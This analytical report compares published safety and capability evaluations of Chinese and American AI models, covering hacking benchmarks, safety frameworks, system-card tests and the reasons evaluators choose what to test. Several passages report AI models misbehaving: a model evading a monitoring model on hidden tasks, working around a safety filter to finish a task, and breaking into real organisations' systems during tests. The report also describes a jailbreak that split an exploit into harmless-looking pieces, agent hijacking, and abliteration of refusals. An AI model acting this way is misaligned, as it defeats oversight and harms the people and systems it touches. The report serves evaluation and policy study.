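On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The score is the share of possible milestones a model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, which gives the attacker the means to take over the target. K3 didn't reach that last milestone in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, writes that those models averaged 76.2% and that the report doesn't name them.

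The gap looks much smaller against the American models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, where Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. The two reports' scores aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in the first and 24% in the second. Even so, K3 was probably only about ten points behind these two models, which were already available to the public in versions with filters.

In the other test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network with about 20 computers. It starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

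| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried seven times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a route through it. A real company with a competent security team would be considerably harder to attack.

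K3 also never refused to attempt the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI mention this as a finding about safeguards, but they didn't test jailbreaks, presumably because K3 complied without them.

Shen presents the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. They do show that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. But K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, also completed an attack that only four public closed models had managed before. According to The Decoder, UK AISI called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

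The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn much more about programming than about hacking. This is plausible, but GLM-5.2 doesn't fit it. The House committees say that Chinese developers in general extracted abilities from American models, yet GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall. The simpler explanation is that the strongest American models had just become much better at hacking.

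### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 with a safety measure that none of CAISI's reports had tested. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the launch post described how Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) also mentioned this reduction.

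Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the model's training. The company measured the effect itself, and Maier noted at the time that outsiders could not check its figures until it released the weights. Outside testers can now run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32%.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Training in general programming could also teach a model to hack, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing it. A developer may therefore be unable to remove much of a model's hacking skill without damaging its coding skill.

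Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because abliteration can switch off refusals in a downloaded model but can't supply knowledge that the model never learned. However, the weights are now available from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, and a skilled attacker with enough computing power could train the model on the missing material, much as OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in biology.

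## What Western developers test on their own models

Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the weights. The leading Western developers have published rules, usually called safety frameworks, for decisions of this kind. A developer chooses a few ways a model could cause very severe harm and sets a capability threshold for each, which is an ability that would make the harm much more likely. It then tests new models against these thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

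Under these rules, developers test capabilities first. A model that can't help with a weapon doesn't need special protection against questions about weapons. If the model can help, the developer adds protection and runs safeguard tests to see whether the protection works. Most early testers of DeepSeek's models began with safeguard tests instead.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, none of them Chinese, that had published a frontier AI safety policy by about the end of 2025. Most are American, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

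### The domains in three frameworks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Legal framework | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Legal framework | Yes |
| Manipulation | Legal framework | Legal framework | Yes |

"Legal framework" means the domain appears in a separate document the company wrote to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

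OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has thresholds called High and Critical. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the High thresholds. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches High in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

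Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. The framework recommends how strongly to protect such a model's weights from theft.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems that people rely on for important work (Anthropic, 2026).

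None of the three companies has a threshold for political bias or user data privacy. Their frameworks cover jailbreaks mainly as a way around the safeguards required when a model has a dangerous ability.

A developer can act before proving that a model is dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

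Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, although it says it remains free to pause.

In the February version of its policy, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. On April 2, Anthropic specified the rate of improvement and said the change made no significant difference to the policy.

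Five days later, Anthropic published a survey in which its technical staff estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of overall progress. If the staff were right, the model would have crossed the threshold as applied to productivity, but METR suspects they overestimated.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

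In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Both have the same weights, but Fable is the public version, with filters against dangerous biology and hacking, while Mythos is for approved users and has looser filters. The number of pages is only a rough measure of effort, but it gives some idea of Anthropic's priorities.

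| Domain, in the card's order | Pages | Main kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | Capability |
| Automated AI research | 9 | Capability |
| Hacking | 14 | Capability, then safeguards |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 | Safeguards and propensity |
| Malicious use of agents | 4 | Safeguards and capability |
| Agent hijacking | 9 | Safeguards |
| Misalignment | 49 | Propensity |

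Another 40 pages cover general capability. Anthropic also spends 27 pages on the model's welfare, more than on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, covers the same safety domains.

Anthropic has a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic ran many of its tests for these thresholds on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its safety training removed.

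Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

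In another exercise, with a harmless goal, five biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, each working with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. The specialists did notice some technical problems that the model had missed.

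The automated tests included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with 22% for expert virologists. Mythos 5.1 also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on two long virology tasks. It did badly on a test of designing DNA that would get past screening by DNA synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

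Anthropic wasn't certain that the model had reached the lower threshold, but treated it as if it had and kept its real-time biology filters in place. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold because it produced few new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and introduced mistakes that only an expert would catch. No published evaluation of a Chinese model seems to include comparable work with experts.

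Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of whether models can automate AI research, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It relies mostly on its staff's experience working with the model. It also uses CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its researchers to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Both kinds of evidence are reasonable, but outsiders can't check them.

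Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with its safeguards off on ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses. The model gained full control of the target program in 222 of 410 attempts. Kimi K3 never gained full control in the British and American governments' tests. In another test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's other defences. Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, did so in 131.

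Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two risk levels for hacking because it had not seen the model invent new kinds of attack. It still added filters to the public version. A monitor checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

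Misalignment takes up the most space. Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts the model in simulated situations and looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or ignoring limits. Its audit of Opus 5.5 covered thousands of situations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic also reviewed Mythos 5.1's training data, examined its internal activity and monitored its behaviour when staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model took actions such as working around a safety filter to finish a user's task.

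Other tests measured whether the model could misbehave undetected if it tried. In LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without a monitoring model detecting them in about 22% of attempts when it didn't reason first, and in 14% when it did. Published propensity tests of Chinese models are much more limited, and include METR's counts of cheating and Neo Research's work on models' awareness of being tested.

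Anthropic was less strict about manipulation than about biology. It had a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run covert political campaigns on simulated social media, including one to discourage people from voting. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range for Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because Claude simulated the campaigns' targets and real people might react differently. That objection is fair, but Anthropic responded to similar doubt in biology by assuming that the model had reached the threshold.

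### Jailbreaks, hijacking and political bias

Anthropic also runs the kinds of test that made headlines about DeepSeek. It sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages, without the filters that protect the public service. The model gave harmless answers 94.7% of the time through the API, and 99.5% of the time with the standing instructions it gets on Claude.ai. Anthropic counts refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects too, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything. Fable 5.1 refused none of those harmless requests through the API.

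The model did worse when it could use tools. Without extra safeguards, it refused 90% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 86% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison.

Anthropic hired outside teams to look for hacking jailbreaks in the public version of Fable 5.1 with its filters on. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 produce some of them, and used a weaker model for the steps that weaponized them. This is hard to stop with a filter that judges each request separately.

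Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's resistance to hijacking on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public contests. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the success rate rose to 1% for an attacker with 15 attempts. Against most of the other companies' models, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. The models tested included Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, so evaluators do sometimes run the same hijacking test on American and Chinese models.

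Gray Swan then trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and used it against Fable 5.1 in the same scenarios. 57% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's additional defences against hijacking cut the success rate to 13%. Real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, so 57% is close to a worst case.

All the successful attacks in that test worked on Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the hacking filter blocks a request. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, a safeguard against misuse, had therefore made the agent easier to hijack. Someone who examined only Fable 5.1's weights would have missed this.

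The card covers political bias in about two pages, starting on page 70, after starting on biological weapons on page 17. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which mostly concerns American politics. CAISI, by contrast, made censorship one of the main findings of its DeepSeek evaluation and named no weapons test.

### Government tests of American models

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and published the results that November and December.

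They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in refusals in most cases. Weak resistance to jailbreaks was therefore not unique to DeepSeek, although the institute's result isn't directly comparable with Cisco's result for R1 two months later.

The institute also ran its hijacking tests on American models first. In the AgentDojo work that NIST described in January 2025, testers targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one they developed succeeded 81% of the time.

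Both institutes have continued to work with American developers. In 2025, CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. UK AISI has tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the institute reported unauthorised behaviour by the model during that work.

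The institutes' published tests of the two countries' models overlap most in hacking, the only domain covered in all five of CAISI's reports on Chinese models. The institutes have also published tests of both countries' models for jailbreaks and hijacking.

Tests of American and Chinese models differ most in biology. In 2024, the institutes measured what American models could do in biology, but CAISI's only published biology test of a Chinese model measured whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions. CAISI has tested Chinese models on software tasks but has not reported any tests of automated AI research. Its reports on Chinese models also cover state narratives, cost and adoption.

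Published reports may also leave out some of the testing of American models, since a developer can fix a fault before the public hears about it.

### What developers' cooperation adds

Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get a version of a closed model that doesn't refuse requests, such as Anthropic's helpful-only Claude, but anyone can make one from an open model. An outside team with the right experts could repeat nearly all of Anthropic's biology tests on an open Chinese model without asking anyone. Lack of access therefore explains little of the gap in biology testing.

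Outsiders who download a model's weights can also study its internal activity, run it as often as they like and read all the reasoning it writes out. With closed models, they need the developer's permission for much of this. For example, METR got ten business days of API access to test Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible.

But evaluators can't tell from a model's weights how a company made or uses it. For the same assessment, Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers.

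When METR assessed Opus 5.5, it also asked whether AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's research during the model's development. Testers can't answer that question about DeepSeek by downloading V4 Pro, because the evidence is inside the company.

Internal records can also reveal accidents. During hacking tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because the testers had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three such incidents. It found a fourth while preparing records for METR, then searched a broader set of about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If something similar happened during DeepSeek's tests, outsiders would probably not find out from the model weights.

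Some evaluators now work inside Western AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. No Chinese developer seems to have announced anything similar with a Western evaluator.

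Evaluators give up some independence in exchange for this access. METR (2026) says it wrote its summary of the Opus 5.5 tests without payment, but that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. DeepSeek had no such say over METR's reports on its models.

Developers that test a model before release can also delay it or improve its safeguards in response to the results. Outsiders who rely on downloading the weights can't test the model until everyone else can download it too.

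### Where the testing falls

The table sorts risk domains by where evaluators have published most of their tests. Exceptions include METR's tests of DeepSeek on AI research and OpenAI's biology tests of Chinese models.

| Mainly Western models | Both | Mainly Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with biological and chemical weapons | Hacking ability | State narratives and censorship |
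| Automated AI research | Jailbreaks | Data sent by apps and websites |
| Misalignment | Agent hijacking | |
| Large-scale manipulation | Refusal of dangerous biology questions | |

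## Why evaluators chose these domains

Few evaluators have explained why they tested a Chinese model for one kind of harm and not another. CAISI had written orders, and OpenAI wanted to know how much its own open-weight model would add to what people could already download. Readers have to infer the other evaluators' reasons from who ran which tests and when.

| Explanation | What evaluators would do if it were right | Basis |
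|---|---|---|
| Orders | Test what the government told them to test | Published orders to CAISI |
| Cost and access | Prefer cheap tests that need no help from the developer | Some costs are published, the motive is inferred |
| Commercial interest | Test what they sell protection against, or what embarrasses a competitor | Products are public, the motive is inferred |
| Buyers' needs | Test for hijacking, data leaks and bad code | Buyers' worries are documented, their influence is inferred |
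| Capability lag | Leave weapons and hacking tests until Chinese models catch up | Lag is measured, the motive is inferred |
| Rivalry | Prefer tests that American models pass | Political aims are documented, their influence is inferred |
| Missing disclosure | Start with basic checks | Disclosure is counted, its influence is inferred |

### CAISI's orders

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation closely matches the White House's orders of July 2025, including in its attention to Communist Party talking points. But some testing came before the orders. Cisco had published its jailbreak test almost six months earlier. CAISI was testing R1 within a week of its release, according to Just Security, and its parent agency had described hijacking tests on Claude that same month. The orders probably influenced what CAISI published more than which tests it could run.

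CAISI's 2026 evaluations match the White House's instructions less closely. CAISI has published no censorship scores since December 2025, although the White House doesn't seem to have withdrawn its instruction to test for censorship. CAISI has never reported a test for backdoors, which the White House also asked for.

CAISI's priorities may have changed. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in May 2026 NIST announced a task force of several agencies to test leading models for national security risks before their release. That could have shifted CAISI's staff from testing for propaganda to testing for hacking, but this is a guess. CAISI may also have decided that another censorship score would add no new information.

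### Cheap tests and expensive ones

A jailbreak test needs a list of prompts and access to the model. Cisco spent less than $50 on its test and published the results 11 days after R1 came out. METR needed a large set of tasks that human experts had already timed, and published its R1 results about six weeks after the release. Cost therefore explains the order of the results better than the choice of domains, since METR tested DeepSeek's models for autonomy without DeepSeek's help, and anyone else with enough money could have done the same.

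CAISI has a modest budget and has tested Chinese models only occasionally, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler, who also wrote the Just Security article, wants Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for this work.

Some biology tests are cheap, so a small budget is not a good reason to leave out biology altogether. SecureBio's virology test is a set of written questions, and Remler cites a score of 38.6% for R1 on the questions without images, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Tests that involve people, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, are expensive. Cost is probably the main reason nobody has published a trial like that with a Chinese model.

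Remler also points to a February 2026 study that tested AI agents on biology and included only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Once such a test exists, adding a model with freely available weights should take little extra work or money. It may not have occurred to the researchers that such a model was worth testing.

### What the testers sell

Security companies mostly test for problems that their products address. Cisco, which sells protection against jailbreaks, reported on DeepSeek's vulnerability to them, and NowSecure, which sells tests of phone apps, reported on weaknesses in DeepSeek's app. Their skills would have led them to the same tests even if they had nothing to sell, so the match doesn't prove a commercial motive.

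Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, is a clear example of an evaluator that tested a risk to its customers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested whether Chinese models write worse code for people who appear to work for the US government. Three of the four Chinese models did, and one produced 130% more security vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the test, showed no such effect.

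Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. That is about 560 per model on average, divided among different users and tasks. Claude was the only American model tested, so the comparison can't show whether other American models behave the same way. Still, the tests came closer to the backdoor test that the White House had asked for than anything CAISI has published.

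Security companies' results don't always favour American models, which suggests the companies didn't set out to make Chinese ones look bad. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives results from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance tools.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Chinese) | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (Chinese) | 87% |
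| Qwen3 VL 32B (Chinese) | 84% |
| Kimi K2 (Chinese) | 42% |
| QwQ 32B (Chinese) | 32% |

A company that sells testing tools can benefit from a result like this, because it suggests that customers can't judge a model by its country of origin and need to test each one. Commercial interest is therefore a better explanation for what these companies test than for which models perform better.

Rival developers also have commercial interests, but those interests differ. Anthropic's chief executive cited a finding about DeepSeek's poor safeguards when arguing for limits on chip sales to China. OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, so it stood to benefit if the Chinese models already contained a lot of biological knowledge. Both companies tested Chinese models in a domain from their own safety frameworks, so the most likely reason for their choice is that they already had the tests.

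### What a buyer worries about

For its November 2026 report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee worked with the House select committee on China to examine how three American companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) shows what buyers have at stake. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help an assistant handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and told the committees that replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months.

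Airbnb has good reason to care whether a guest's message could hijack its assistant and expose another guest's details. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether Qwen can explain how to grow a virus. If someone used Qwen to make a weapon, the harm would be what economists call an externality, because the victims would have no connection to Airbnb. The attacker could also have downloaded the model without Airbnb's involvement.

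Some buyers distrust the models even when they run them on their own machines. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. Lambert says people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because they come from China. Those companies know that the weights can't send data back to the developers, but they worry that a model might put backdoors into the code it writes or subtly bring Chinese values into their business. They can't rule this out because the developers keep the training data private.

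Government buyers have similar concerns. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European Union agencies are trying out Chinese models on secure systems, and advises that models run locally still need testing, access controls and oversight. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. Hijacking tests measure a risk that depends on this wider system.

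This explanation fits the tests of hijacking, data leaks and insecure code well. It also explains why Gray Swan ran its hijacking tests on both American and Chinese models, since a company choosing between Claude and Qwen needs to compare them. But buyers also worry about backdoors, so one would expect many more backdoor tests than CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's.

Buyers' needs also help explain why biology tests are scarce. If customers won't pay for tests of mass-casualty risks, someone else has to. The leading American developers test their own models because their safety frameworks require it. Testing Chinese open-weight models is left to nonprofits, rival developers and governments. CAISI is the obvious candidate because biosecurity is among its duties, but it has published little on the subject, and buyers' needs don't explain why.

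### Models that trailed the American ones

When DeepSeek released R1, American companies had already tested whether more capable models could help with biological weapons and hacking, and had judged the danger limited. An evaluator could reasonably assume that R1 was no more dangerous and test what it refused to do instead. By that reasoning, evaluators should have started testing for dangerous capabilities as Chinese models improved.

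That happened with hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed as well as an American model released four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, and as well as one released seven months earlier on longer attacks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 only for hacking. The next month, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

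General concern about AI-enabled hacking may also have contributed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Governments might have tested more models for hacking that summer even if the Chinese ones had fallen further behind.

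The change also partly reflects what evaluators published. UK AISI compares its 2026 result with internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it had been testing such models for hacking while most of the public discussion was about jailbreaks and censorship. In June 2026, Remler complained that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. That was a fair description of the public record, but the institute may have tested Chinese models without reporting it.

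The lag explains much less about biology. Anthropic added its bioweapons protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Chinese models were four to eight months behind, they would have matched Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026. From then on, evaluators could no longer point to an equally capable American model that was safe without protections, because Opus 4 had protections that downloaded Chinese models lacked.

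By this reasoning, CAISI should have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on biology in April 2026, when it found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which came out after Opus 4. CAISI reported no such test, and its July report on GLM-5.2 covered only safeguards in biology. So the lag is a good reason for the lack of biology tests in early 2025, but not in 2026.

Remler rejects the reasoning behind the explanation. He argues that evaluators should measure risk "in absolute terms", by what a Chinese model can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous however far ahead American models are. His argument holds for attackers who can't access the best American models or who fear that an American company would notice.

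The House Homeland Security Committee gives a recent example from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were well behind the best American models at the time. The example doesn't show how much the model contributed, since skilled hackers broke into banks long before they had AI.

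### What the House committees and CNAS want

If rivalry with China decided what evaluators published, they would choose tests that American models pass and say little about what Chinese models do well. CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more than GPT-5-mini fits this pattern, but its 2026 findings that V4 Pro was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well do not. Rivalry more clearly influences what politicians want from the tests.

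The House committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models, barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and evaluating Chinese models systematically.

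The committees were also interested in American industry. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. None of their five main findings mentions biological weapons. Their evidence on risk includes insecure code, GLM-5.3's hacking ability and how cheaply people can remove the model's safeguards.

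A bill in Congress would combine the two aims more openly. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An agency with that job would have a reason to look for risks but no reason to report that a Chinese model had done well.

Remler's recommendations are more specific about what evaluators should test.

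| Who would test | What they would test for | Who would see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, within 72 hours of a release | At least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship | The public |
| Companies that host Chinese models | Jailbreaks, hijacking, bias, backdoors and weak guardrails | The public |
| Energy Department's national laboratories | Military planning, autonomous hacking and design of biological weapons | Government, with unclassified summaries |

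Remler is worried about biological weapons and complains that the most rigorous studies of them leave out Chinese models. Yet he asks that public assessments include at least the tests CAISI ran in 2025, and he would assess bioweapons design in a secret programme. A 72-hour deadline also favours quick tests. If Congress and the administration did everything he asks, public reports on Chinese models might still cover censorship more than biology.

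Governments may already be testing models without publishing the results. The House report has a classified annex. The report also says that NIST has identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, although CAISI doesn't seem to have published a report on that model. The gap in public biology tests could therefore be much wider than the gap in actual testing, but nobody outside government can check.

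Remler says the "Western AI community's fixation on U.S. frontier systems" has exaggerated the danger of American models and given Chinese developers a "free pass". This fits the published record on biology and automated AI research, but not on jailbreaks, for which DeepSeek's models were among the most tested in the world.

His own report is less reliable on censorship. He claims there, as in his later article, that each new generation of Chinese models is closer to the Communist Party's positions, and cites CAISI's Chinese-language scores of 9.3% for R1 and 25.7% for R1-0528. But V3.1, which DeepSeek released after both, scored 12%, and he reports around 14% for a later Qwen model.

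### Responses from China

The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated parts of Remler's report, and the business site Huxiu republished them as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In an introduction, the magazine's editors call the report a product of "confrontational" thinking. They argue that it describes security threats in order to lobby the American government to suppress China, which they say it already does. They add that the United States has long used its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, and that Chinese technology now threatens this monopoly.

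The editors have a point about the motive. Remler wrote in Just Security that the United States should take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers", and he presents better testing as a way to support such action. But the editors don't dispute any of the measurements in their introduction. The translation also omits the original's chapter on censorship, influence campaigns and security flaws, which falls between those on biological weapons and industry. Without it, their readers would have had trouble judging the evidence for which CAISI is best known.

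Other Chinese institutions have tested for the same risks. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of roughly 100 pages, and Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes their priorities and results as similar to those of Western researchers. The difference in domains disappears when one team tests both countries' models with the same questions, which suggests that the difference comes from who does the testing and for whom, not from the models.

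### What Chinese developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published results for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies may have tested models privately.

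Counting every model separately probably makes the record look a little worse than it is. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 32 models, according to Remler, and SemiAnalysis counted only results that it could match to a specific model. Even so, a buyer who picked one of the 857 models at random would almost certainly find no results for it.

Chinese testing bodies don't fill the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. It has found serious risks in Chinese models but published most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. Its update a year later reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI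 Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

Outside evaluators therefore have to start with basic questions. Anthropic publishes refusal rates for each new Claude model, so outsiders learn little by measuring them again. For most Chinese models, the first outside test of refusal rates may produce the only public figure.

Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentions testing for biological risks. If outside evaluators were only filling in what developers leave out, biology would have been one of the first things they tested. Missing disclosure explains well why so many outsiders test Chinese models, but only partly explains which risks they choose.

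### Whether refusal tests are worth running

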